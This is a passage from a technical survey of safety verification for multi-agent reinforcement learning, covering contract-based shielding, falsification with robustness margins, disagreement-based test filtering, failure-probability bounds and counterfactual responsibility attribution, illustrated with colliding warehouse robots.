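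The second rule is sound, but it also forbids some safe choices. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a nearly identical example in which the team earns the most reward at (1, 0). That choice is safe, but the rule forbids it. In the robot example, the rule would forbid each robot from going whenever they meet, so neither would get through.

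According to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety. Part of the answer is that the agents' local properties must together imply the team's guarantee, and each agent must be able to satisfy its own property whatever the others do. Collision avoidance usually fails the second condition, since no robot can avoid every collision by itself.

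### Promises that depend on other agents

A contract relaxes that condition by requiring each agent's promise to hold only while stated assumptions about the other agents hold. The usual notation is ⟨assumption⟩ agent ⟨promise⟩.

Brorholt and colleagues use a line of cars to show why the assumptions matter. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres, and each controlled car sees only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. For each car, they tried to compute a shield, which is a filter that blocks unsafe actions. With no assumption about the car behind, a shield existed only for the last car. Any other car might be hit from behind, and the damage would stop it, so it could no longer control the gap in front. When they added the assumption that the car behind would not hit the one in front, shields existed for all the cars.

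These contracts also made the shields much faster to compute. With three cars, two of them controlled, and gaps of at most 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the individual shields took 3 seconds. When gaps could reach the full 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. An individual shield took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues could reuse it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

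However, the result holds only under its assumptions. If somebody replaces the last car with one that has no shield, the proof for the car in front of it no longer applies.

Contracts can also help identify the cause of a failure, although neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Adalat and colleagues use them for this. If an agent violates its guarantee while its assumptions hold, that agent is at fault. If an assumption failed first, the engineer should look at whatever violated it. If every agent met its guarantee and the team still failed, the fault is in the contract.

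The collision between A and B can fit any of these cases, depending on how the engineer wrote B's part:

- B promises to wait whenever A is at the junction. B broke this promise, so B is at fault.
- B promises to wait whenever its sensor reports a partner, assuming that the sensor reports every partner. The assumption failed, so the sensor is at fault.
- B promises to wait whenever its sensor reports a partner, and the contract contains no assumption about the sensor. Everyone kept their promises, so the contract is incomplete.

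A contract therefore assigns responsibility only as its writer chose beforehand. This is useful when different companies supply the robots, but it does not show which change would have prevented the collision.

### Promises that excuse each other

Contracts can fail when agents' promises depend on each other in a circle. Suppose robot A promises not to hit robot B as long as B does not hit A, and B promises the same in return. If both move and collide, both promises are still technically true, because each robot promised only on the condition that the other did not hit it.

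Brorholt and colleagues rule this out by putting the agents in order. Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of earlier ones, so the first relies on no other agent. This ordering suits a line of cars, but not robots that have to give way to each other in different places.

Adalat and colleagues allow circular assumptions and check the whole contract at once. They start with a team guarantee that a finite trace can refute, such as □¬collision, and a contract with one promise per agent. They then proceed as follows:

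1. Turn each promise into a monitor, a small automaton that enters a bad state as soon as a trace breaks the promise.
2. Combine the monitors with a model of the environment.
3. Remove every combined state in which a monitor is in a bad state.
4. In each remaining state, look for a non-empty set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of permitted actions leads only to remaining states. If there are no such sets, remove the state.
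5. Repeat step 4 until no more states drop out.

The contract is certified if its promises together imply the guarantee and the initial state survives. The permitted actions in each surviving state become the agents' shields. By construction, any combination of permitted actions leads to another surviving state, so the agents can choose independently without ever breaking the guarantee.

When A and B meet, for example, the sets {go} for A and {go} for B fail step 4 because the agents would collide. The sets {go, wait} for A and {wait} for B pass, as do {wait} for A and {go, wait} for B. A contract in which B promises to give way selects the first passing pair, so A can go safely.

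The proof assumes that agents act in step and that each can work out its own permitted actions from what it has observed. *VACS* (2026), which describes contract-based shields for reasoning agents, also requires agents to act in lock-step rounds, and its guarantee does not cover asynchronous updates. The second assumption fails for robot B, which cannot tell that "go" is forbidden when it does not observe A. Adalat and colleagues work with games in which the agents' policies can use the full state, so this kind of failure cannot arise.

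### Contract shields in six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues generated candidate contracts automatically, certified as many as they could before training, and let the learning algorithm switch to a different certified contract between blocks of episodes. They compared the results with those of ordinary local shields, which permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do.

| Benchmark | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | Ordinary local shields possible |
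|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Flatland (trains) | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Connector (routing) | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | no |

Pressure Plate shows most clearly what a contract adds. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal, and the runner must always have a way back until it gets there. Without a promise from the door holders, one might leave and cut off the runner's way back, so the ordinary shields kept the runner out of the doorways altogether. In the certified contract, each holder promises to stay on its plate until somebody reaches the goal, so the runner may cross.

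In the three benchmarks where ordinary local shields were possible, Adalat and colleagues report that contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a single shielded controller for the whole team. These comparisons rest on three training runs per setting, but they support the main claim that strict local rules prevent safe and valuable cooperation.

The method still suffers from state explosion, because certification uses a combined model of the environment and all the monitors, which grows with the team. Allowing circular promises therefore brought back much of the computation that checking agents separately was meant to avoid. The default car platoon had three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20, while Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars with far larger ranges by computing each shield from one car's view.

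Contracts also cannot express probabilistic guarantees, which Adalat and colleagues leave to future work. A contract can require that robots never collide (□¬collision), but not that the probability of a collision is at most 0.8%. It cannot require that every robot eventually gets through either, because no finite trace can refute that, so the reward has to encourage it instead.

### What a rejected contract reveals

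When a contract fails certification, the algorithm tries the next one. If none passes, it returns only "failure", so the engineer gets no trace and does not learn which promise was the problem.

A refusal is also weak evidence against the team. Adalat and colleagues searched only short formulas and stopped after a fixed number of candidates, so they might have missed a suitable contract that was slightly longer or further down the list.

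If the promises do not imply the team's guarantee, there must be a trace in which every agent keeps its promise and the guarantee still fails. A standard model checker should be able to produce that trace. For the rules "go when you have priority" and "go when you see nobody", it would return the collision between A and B, which the separate checks missed.

The other reason for rejection is that the agents cannot keep their promises from the initial state. Every choice of permitted actions then eventually allows some combination that breaks a promise. This is harder to explain with an example because a single trace isn't enough, and the evidence has to be a branching plan that covers each possible choice.

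Certification is likewise weak evidence about the trained networks, since the shield limits what they can do. A network may rank a forbidden action highest in every episode without causing a violation. Adalat and colleagues record how often the shields intervene, and an engineer could use these records for diagnosis. Each intervention identifies an agent, a state and an action that the contract forbids there, although the team might have avoided a collision even without the shield.

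## Searching simulations for failing episodes

Falsification requires only a simulator, whereas certifying a contract requires a model of the environment that is small enough to compute with. The analyst runs the actual trained networks, so a failing trace can't come from an inaccurate copy of the policies, although the simulator may still differ from the real junctions. Failing episodes are hard to find because they are rare.

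### Margins

A collision log records only whether robots collided. Suppose the robots must stay at least 0.5 metres apart, and that two robots come within 3 metres of each other in one episode and within 0.6 metres in another. The log treats both episodes as safe, but the second was nearly a failure, and slightly different starting positions might have made it one. A margin captures this difference. For robots i and j it is

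ρᵢⱼ = minₜ (dᵢⱼ(t) − 0.5),

where dᵢⱼ(t) is the distance between them at step t. The two episodes have margins of 2.5 and 0.1, and a negative margin means that the robots came too close. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The analyst looks for the starting conditions with the lowest margin and saves every trace whose margin is negative.

Most guarantees combine several conditions. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use the first three rules below, and the last two apply the same idea to time.

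| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ | the smallest margin at any step |
| φ within 50 steps | the largest margin in the first 50 steps |

"And" takes the minimum over its parts because one violated part violates the whole, and "or" takes the maximum because one satisfied part is enough.

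One requirement in the study is that a platoon of cars must be moving if all its cars are a safe distance apart. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its margin is max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)). Suppose the closest cars are 4 metres further apart than they need to be, but the platoon is stationary when its speed should be at least 1 metre per second. The margin is then max(−4, −1) = −1, which is a violation.

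This example also shows a weakness of the rules, which compare metres with metres per second. If a team has a distance margin of 0.5 metres and a speed margin of 0.1 metres per second, the minimum is 0.1, and the search will try to reduce the speed margin. If distance were measured in kilometres, the distance margin would be 0.0005, and the search would try to reduce that instead. The analyst therefore has to scale the margins sensibly or search for each violation separately.

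### Which margins identify a pair

The information a negative margin gives about the agents involved depends on whether the requirement applies to one agent (local), two agents (mutual) or the whole team (global).

Suppose the mutual margins in one episode are −0.2 for A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 1.5 for A and C. The negative margin shows that A and B came too close, because it doesn't depend on any other robot's position. An analyst who stores only the combined margin, min(−0.2, 0.9, 1.5) = −0.2, can't tell which pair came too close. Keeping the margins separate takes little extra storage, since a team of n agents has only n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

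The margin still shows only where the failure appeared, since C may have forced A to swerve into B's path.

The formula also has to be right. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the mutual requirement as "distance ≥ 0" for walking robots and "distance > 0" for cars, and they count only values below zero as violations. An ordinary distance is never negative, so a collision would not count as a violation under either formula. Their programs presumably measured the gap between the bodies in some other way, but anyone repeating the experiment should subtract a minimum separation from the distance, as in the formula for ρᵢⱼ.

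### Bayesian optimisation on three teams

Each margin costs one simulated episode, so the analyst wants to choose the next episode carefully. Bayesian optimisation does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untested starting conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The 2023 search by Gangopadhyay and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. Set lower and upper bounds for each uncertain starting quantity, such as a car's position or speed.
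2. Run some episodes within these bounds and calculate the margin for each requirement.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each margin.
4. Use the models to choose the next starting conditions, favouring low predicted margins and poorly explored regions.
5. If the resulting trace has a negative margin, save it and exclude the failing region around it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the search has covered the whole space or used up its budget.

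Using a separate model for each requirement helps because the minimum of several smooth functions has kinks wherever a different requirement becomes the worst one, and a Gaussian process fits kinks badly. Gangopadhyay and colleagues took this design from *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) and report that it finds more failures than a single model.

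*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. Step 5 addresses this by excluding a region, which forces the search to look elsewhere but may also hide a different failure that starts nearby.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues searched for failing episodes in three teams they had trained for reward alone. In MultiWalker, two bipedal robots carry a package. In cooperative cruise control, three cars drive as a platoon. In the multi-agent ant, each agent controls different legs of one robot, which must keep its balance and avoid the walls beside it.

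| Team | Local | Mutual | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWalker | 133 (hull angle) | 12 (collision) | 11 (package) |
| Cruise control | 25 (leaving the path) | 50 (collision) | 21 (platoon not moving) |
| Ant | 115 (hitting a wall) | no requirement | 70 (losing balance) |

Local violations make up 85% of the failing traces in MultiWalker, while just over half of those in cruise control are collisions between two cars. This suggests that the walkers mostly have trouble with their own posture and the cars mostly have trouble avoiding each other. These numbers do not measure failure rates, because the search deliberately concentrated on failing regions and the starting ranges have no probabilities attached. Finding 133 tilted walkers and 12 collisions therefore does not mean that tilting is eleven times as common in use.

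The study also made little use of the mutual margins' main advantage, which is identifying which pair of agents failed. Two walkers form only one pair, so there was nothing to identify. The three cars form three pairs, but the study reports their 50 collisions as a single total. Gangopadhyay and colleagues also did not compare Bayesian optimisation with random testing on these teams. They cite earlier evidence that Bayesian optimisation finds more counterexamples, but that evidence comes from single agents.

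An analyst can learn little about a policy from a failure that no policy could have prevented. Ten of the ant's failing traces began in states from which it could not recover. The analyst should remove such states from the search, or at least report them separately.

Chance events complicate the search further. When A and B meet, B misses A only 5% of the time, so the same starting positions usually give a safe margin and occasionally a negative one. The results of a search over positions alone would therefore depend mostly on luck. If the analyst also searches over the chance events, the search will always select episodes in which B misses A. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore treats finding the most likely failure as a separate task, in which the search weighs each failure by the probability of the disturbances that produce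 it. For the robots, the most likely failure would be the A–B collision, with probability 0.006.

### Testing where the agents disagree

A margin is available only after an episode has run. DisQ, the filter whose results appeared earlier in the comparison of average returns, decides beforehand whether an episode is worth running. Gross and colleagues designed it for agents trained by Q-learning, in which each agent i learns a function Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) that estimates the return after it takes action a on observation oᵢ. Let Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) be the highest of these estimates in state s. The Q-value gap is the total disagreement between all pairs of agents:

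D(s) = Σ_{i<j} |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(s)|.

All agents receive the same reward, so their estimates should be similar. DisQ runs an episode only if D exceeds a threshold λ in the starting state. Calculating D requires evaluating each agent's network once, without running a simulation.

A simplified example without robot C shows why disagreement might predict failure. The team's return is 10 when nobody meets, 9 when one robot waits for the other, and −11 when they collide. When A and B meet, A cannot tell whether B has seen it. With a 5% chance that B has not, A's expected return is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−11) = 8. If B has seen A, B's expected return is 9, which differs from A's by 1. If B has missed A, B's expected return is almost 10, because a junction that looks empty usually is, and the difference is almost 2. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore select only the meeting that ends in a collision.

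The filter can miss a failure when the agents make the same mistake. In the same example, if A also fails to see B, both expect almost 10, so the gap nearly vanishes even though they still collide.

DisQ cannot test every team because it needs a separate value estimate from each agent, and many training methods don't produce one. MAPPO, for example, normally trains one value network for all agents, so the gap between their estimates is zero. Gangopadhyay and colleagues trained their teams with MAPPO, so DisQ would not work on those teams.

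### Setting the threshold

Gross and colleagues used the first 25 episodes of each test budget for calibration and set λ to the 90th percentile of the gaps in their starting states, so DisQ should select about 10% of later candidates. Over many simulated calibrations, it selected 12.8% on average, but the share ranged from 4.4% to 24.6% in the middle 90% of cases. Two repetitions of the same test could therefore run very different numbers of episodes. With a 99th-percentile threshold, which should select 1% of candidates, the share ranged from 0.4% to 12.1%.

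A developer could easily avoid this problem. The gap depends only on the starting state, so calibration doesn't require running any episodes. Gross and colleagues measured the gap in 10,000 starting states per team to check their thresholds, and a developer could use the same large sample to set λ.

### What the filter found

Gross and colleagues used four environments: Simple Spread, Speaker Listener, Coin Collector and Knight Wizard Zombies, in which a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight. They tested Simple Spread with two to six agents and trained every team both centrally and separately, which gave 16 settings. Each method ran 25 times with a budget of 1,000 episodes per run, or 25,000 in total. Candidates that DisQ skipped counted towards the budget.

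The genetic search started from 200 random sets of agent positions, kept the two with the lowest returns, and combined and altered them to produce the next 200. As before, an episode counts as a failure if its return falls in the lowest 5% of returns from random episodes. This measure is only loosely related to visible coordination errors.

The filter worked best in Speaker Listener with separately trained agents:

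| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random, with filter | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search, with filter | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Genetic search with the filter found about four-fifths as many failures as random testing in less than a fifth of the episodes, which saves a lot of time when the simulator is slow. Plain genetic search found the most failures in total, and it found more than the filtered version in all 16 settings, because the filtered version ran far fewer episodes. Gross and colleagues did not test what would happen if DisQ kept generating candidates until it had run 25,000 episodes, which would be the fairest comparison for a developer who can run that many.

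Across the 16 settings, the filter significantly raised the failure rate of random testing in 10 and made no significant difference in five. In the remaining setting, Simple Spread with three centrally trained agents, it lowered the rate from 5.0% of episodes to 3.4%. Adding the filter to genetic search in that setting also lowered the failure rate, from 20.7% to 5.9%.

Adding the filter to genetic search raised the failure rate in eight settings and lowered it in the other eight. Gross and colleagues claim that DisQ improves on existing methods in most settings, which is well supported for random testing but not for genetic search.

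The filter also depends on good value estimates. In Simple Spread with two centrally trained agents, it selected fewer failures than random testing for most of the partly trained teams. It found failures at a rate of 2.7% after 10 million training steps and 7.7% after 100 million. But in the main experiment, also after 100 million steps and apparently with the same set-up, the rate was only 5.5%, which was not significantly above random. The benefit may vary considerably between training runs, so a developer should compare the filter with a small random sample before relying on it.

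### Failures without a gap

In Knight Wizard Zombies, the filter did not significantly change the failure rate under either training arrangement. To find out why, Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes per team and checked whether the gap exceeded the threshold at the start, only later, or never.

| Failing episodes | Gap at start | Gap only later | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
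| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Simple Spread (2), centralised | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread (2), decentralised | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |

About 10% of all episodes start with a gap by construction, so a figure near 10% in the first column means the gap is uninformative. In the zombie game, 63–85% of failures never show a gap, so no filter of this kind could select them. The wizard has little to do at the start, and the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variance in return.

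In the separately trained Simple Spread team, by contrast, most failures do show a gap, but usually after the episode has begun. Gross and colleagues suggest monitoring D during the episode. The gap exceeded the threshold at some point in 81.8% of failing episodes and 37.6% of the others. Since only about 6% of episodes failed, roughly 12% of the flagged episodes would be failures. That is twice the base rate, but a system that stops the robots whenever they disagree would still have far too many false alarms. For centrally trained teams, the gap was about equally common in failing and other episodes, so monitoring would not help.

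Gross and colleagues also present the gap between agents' estimates of the return as an explanation of failures, based on two examples. In one, the two agents' estimates differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. Both estimates were around −40, but the actual return was −83, so both were too high by about 43, nearly ten times the gap between them. An engineer would learn more by asking why both estimates were so high than why they differed.

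### Looking for different kinds of failure

A hundred failing traces are of little use if they all show agent A hitting agent B at the same junction. Diversity-driven testing therefore rewards the search when it finds failures that differ from earlier ones. In work on single agents, *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) searched for failures that were both likely and varied, and found up to 83% more unique failures in a self-driving task and up to 40% more in a parking task than searching for likely failures alone.

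*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to teams. Its method, MASTest, measures how much the behaviour of individual agents and of the whole team varies, and changes actions at states it rates as critical. It found 71–300% more distinct failure patterns than other methods in a navigation task and 50–500% more in StarCraft II.

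MASTest did much worse in a later comparison. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) looked for episodes in which a team's rewards were shared unfairly. MASTest found fewer of these than random testing in all six combinations of three environments and two training algorithms. In one navigation task, it averaged 1 per run, against 84 for random testing. This shows that variety alone is a poor guide when the search targets something other than the guarantee being tested. MASTest was not designed to find unfair rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that it is bad at finding collisions.

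Wang and Xie's own method found the most failures in every combination, but their reported counts are inconsistent. They state a budget of 18,000 episodes per run for every method, yet report an average of 20,592 failures per run for their method in a foraging task, although each episode can contribute at most one failure. Their method may have exceeded the budget, since it generates three pools of 7,500 random episodes, or 22,500 in total, not counting the rest of the search. The size of its advantage is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a consistent count.

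### Disturbing the agents

Perturbation-based testing looks for failures by altering what the agents observe or do. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attacked observations, actions and rewards, and found that many leading algorithms performed poorly under all three kinds of attack. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an evolutionary search to choose which agents to attack and which joint actions would do the most damage, then altered those agents' observations to induce these actions.

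A trace from a perturbed run shows that the team fails under that disturbance, but the undisturbed policies may never produce that trace. If a tester forces B to observe "nobody here" at every meeting with A, the robots collide in 100% of those meetings, although they collide in only 5% without the forced observation. Changing an action directly, as MASTest does, departs further from the team's normal behavior, because the agent's own policy might never choose that action in that state. The analyst can check whether the failure depends on the disturbance by replaying the episode without it. If the failure disappears, the trace is a counterexample only to a guarantee that covers the disturbance.

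Perturbation is the right test when the guarantee covers it, as it should for robots with unreliable sensors. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures performance during a disturbance, then starts a new episode from the resulting state to measure whether the team recovers. For the robots, this second step would distinguish a collision caused by glare from a deadlock that continues after the glare has gone.

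### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that n independent random episodes contain no collision. If the true collision probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the robots complete n episodes without a collision, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below about 3/n. Supporting the 0.8% limit this way requires 375 episodes without a collision.

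This bound holds only if starting conditions and chance events occur as often in testing as they will in use. It also applies only to the overall rate. A thousand episodes include about 20 meetings between A and C, and if none of these ends in a collision, the collision rate in such meetings could still be as high as 14%.

A guided search violates the formula's assumptions because it uses the results of earlier episodes to choose the starting conditions of later ones. For example, the robots might start near the north entrance in 1% of random episodes and collide whenever they do. If the first few tests produce low but positive margins near the south entrance, the guided search may spend the next 1,000 episodes there and could easily miss the fault. A test of 1,000 random episodes would almost certainly find it, since the chance of missing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

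Similarly, if DisQ filtered the episodes and none of the 1,000 it selected failed, the 3/n bound would apply only to starting states with a gap. In the separately trained Simple Spread team, 78% of failures began in states without a gap.

The analyst can still test risky situations more often than they occur, provided that the sampling probabilities are known. This is the idea behind importance sampling, which the 2020 survey recommends for estimating the probability of rare failures. If q(x) is the probability of choosing episode x in testing and p(x) its probability in use, the estimated failure probability is

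p̂ = (1/n) Σ fail(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ),

where the sum runs over the n tested episodes and fail is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The robot operator could simulate only episodes in which robots meet, keeping the three kinds of meeting in their usual proportions. Meetings occur in 20% of real episodes, so each collision counts as 0.2. In 1,000 such episodes, the operator would expect 50 collisions and an estimate of 0.2 × 50/1,000 = 1.0%. The standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 ordinary random episodes. If none of n episodes had a collision, the bound would be 0.2 × 3/n, so 75 episodes would be enough to support the 0.8% limit. These calculations assume that robots can collide only when they meet and that they meet in 20% of real episodes.

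*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure serves all the main purposes of testing at once, because it also finds individual failures and identifies the most likely one. This makes the approach especially suitable for a guarantee such as P≤0.008(◇collision).

Bayesian optimisation is another way to draw a conclusion from a search that finds no failures. Ghosh and colleagues claim that their method can prove a controller safe if the margins are as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes. A smooth margin cannot drop far between two nearby tests, so enough high values rule out a negative one in between. Real margins are often less smooth. If B's camera has a narrow blind spot, moving A by a few centimetres could change the margin from 2 to −0.2, and the Gaussian process would still confidently predict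 safety there.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes smooth, continuous requirements. After repairing the MultiWalker team, they searched it again for 200 iterations and found only positive margins. The search did not sample episodes at random, and even 200 random episodes without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

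## Tracing a failure to the agents that caused it

A failing trace of the A–B collision shows that both robots went, but not which of them caused the collision. We can test for causes by replaying the episode with one thing changed. This is the but-for test, also used in law, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

### Replaying the collision with one action changed

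The replay has to keep everything else the same, including luck. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, do this by rewriting the Dec-POMDP as a structural causal model, in which every random step becomes a fixed function with its own source of noise. Agent i's action at step t is then

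aᵢₜ = gᵢₜ(hᵢₜ, uᵢₜ),

where hᵢₜ is the agent's history and uᵢₜ is the noise. States and observations have similar equations, so one set of noise values determines the whole trace. To test an action, the engineer replaces its equation with a different action and solves the other equations again with the same noise.

| Change | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | goes | goes, having missed A | collision |
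| A waits | waits | goes | no collision |
| B waits | goes | waits | no collision |
| C acts differently | goes | goes, having missed A | collision |

The collision would not have happened if either A or B had waited, so both of their actions pass the but-for test. C's action fails the test and, as with the minimal label sets in model checking, the engineer didn't have to decide beforehand whether C mattered.

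Reusing the simulator's random seed does not always keep random events the same. If agent A waits and the simulator therefore draws one fewer random number, every later event receives a different number. A safer design gives each agent its own random number at each step.

The engineer can also change what a robot observes. If B is given the observation "A is here", it waits, so its policy is sound and its sensor is the problem. No observation would make A wait, because A's policy is to go whenever it meets B. Triantafyllou and colleagues change only actions, so their method would attribute the failure to B's decision to go without distinguishing a bad policy from a bad sensor.

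For the 0.8% limit, the engineer has to replay all three kinds of collision and add up the probability that each change removes. The collision probability would fall from 1.0% to 0.4% if B always waited when it met A, and to 0.7% if C always waited when it met B. Both are within the limit. If C always waited when it met A, the probability would still be 0.9%, so C's failure to wait for A does not pass the but-for test for this guarantee, although it does cause individual collisions.

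### When no single change is enough

In a different failure, A and C both stop in the only corridor to B's exit, and B misses its 50-step deadline. If only one of them moved, the other would still block the corridor, so neither action passes the but-for test by itself. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) begins with a well-known version of this problem, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

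The usual solution is to test sets of actions and keep only minimal ones, those from which nothing can be left out. In the corridor, the minimal set contains A's stop and C's stop. An agent's degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced, is then

m / k,

where k is the number of actions that have to change and m is how many of them belong to the agent. If an agent appears in several minimal sets, the largest value counts. A and C each get 1/2 for blocking the corridor. For the collision, A and B each get 1, because either could have prevented it alone. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees need not add up to a fixed total.

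Sequences of decisions create a further problem. Suppose A needs steps 5 and 6 to cross the junction, B needs only one step, and glare hides A from B at both steps. B goes at step 5 and they collide. If the replay makes B wait at step 5, B still sees nobody at step 6, so it goes and hits A. B has to wait at both steps to avoid the collision. But B never chose to go at step 6 in the real episode, because it had already crashed, so it seems wrong to count its action at that step as a cause.

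Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore split the minimal set into a cause and a contingency, according to what the agent knew when it acted:

- An action belongs to the cause if the agent has the same information at that step in the replay as in the original trace.
- An action belongs to the contingency if the agent's information at that step is different.

B's decision to go at step 5 is the cause, and waiting at step 6 is the contingency. Under the original formula, B's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because two actions have to change to prevent the collision. A's degree is 1, because A could have prevented it by changing one action. B gets less responsibility than A only because it would have made a second mistake.

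To remove this advantage, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingencies out of k. They also average m/k over all the ways of preventing the failure, using weights the analyst chooses. With equal weights, A and B each get 1/2.

Another mistake is to keep the other agents' actions fixed during the replay. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. Under Halpern and Pearl's widely used definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote and the poison had both gone into the wine. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. An engineer who changes A's action but holds B to its recorded moves can reach a false conclusion in the same way, since B might have reacted to the change.

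### One drawn game with 19 explanations

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their definitions on a card game for two teams of two. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, all four play a card, and the team with the higher total wins a prize worth between 1 and N points. In one five-card game, every player always played the card equal to the prize, so every round was tied and the game ended 0–0.

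The researchers looked for sets of up to four changes that would have made the first team win, and found 19. Player 1 could have played a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5 in the first round, with the players otherwise following their usual rules. Player 2 could also have played a low card first, but a later card would then have had to change too. Several other solutions required changes by both players.

The two responsibility formulas rank the players in opposite orders:

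| Formula | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest m/k | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average over all 19, equal weights | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The first formula gives Player 1 the larger share because Player 1 had the simplest remedy, while the second gives Player 2 the larger share because Player 2 had more remedies. Both are reasonable ways to measure influence, so an engineer should be wary of retraining whichever agent has the larger share. The list of 19 remedies is more useful than either pair of shares.

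The choice of definition matters in other games too. In half of the games with six cards per player, where the team makes 12 decisions, the Halpern–Pearl definition miscategorized at least two actions and the plain but-for test at least three, judged by what the agent knew. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the formula.

This evidence is limited because the players followed simple hand-written rules, and the researchers judged the definitions by how well they matched intuition in short stories about poison and antidotes. Nobody has shown that the resulting shares help an engineer repair a trained team.

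### The cost of searching and the problem of unknown luck

Testing sets of actions takes many replays. If five agents act for 50 steps and each action has four alternatives, there are 1,000 possible single changes, about 498,000 pairs of changes and about 165 million triples.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic reduce this number with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly tries changes that have looked promising so far. Once the search finds a set of changes that prevents the failure, it skips every larger set that contains it, because those sets can't be minimal. In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, the method found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion.

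These results assume that the analyst knows the noise behind the trace. A simulator can record the noise, but a robot in a warehouse leaves no record of it. When the noise is unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw 10 sets of noise values consistent with the trace, analyse each and average the results. In the largest games for which they could calculate exact answers, the error was at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs. Since a degree lies between 0 and 1, an error of 0.25 can easily change which agent ranks first. More computation would not remove this error, because the trace doesn't contain enough information about the noise.

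The probabilities in a Dec-POMDP also don't determine whether a different action would have prevented a failure. Suppose B's brakes fail 10% of the time, whether B brakes gently or hard, and in the recorded episode B braked gently and the brakes failed. If one fault disables both kinds of braking, hard braking would have failed too. If the two kinds fail independently, hard braking would have worked 90% of the time. Both models predict the same data because B never brakes in both ways at once, but they disagree about whether hard braking would probably have prevented the collision. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore had to assume a particular form for the noise.

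Simulated counterexamples have an advantage over incident reports from deployed teams of agents. An engineer who logs the random numbers can determine exactly whether the failure would have happened but for an agent's actions, at least in the simulator.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An early action often changes the outcome by changing what the teammates do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduced a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen group of agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extended it to the whole effect. For a trace τ with outcome Y, the total effect of changing one action to a is

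E[Y if the agent had done a | τ] − Y(τ).

"Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making" starts from the effect that changing one agent's action would have had on the outcome. It splits this effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment, then divides the first part among the agents with Shapley values.

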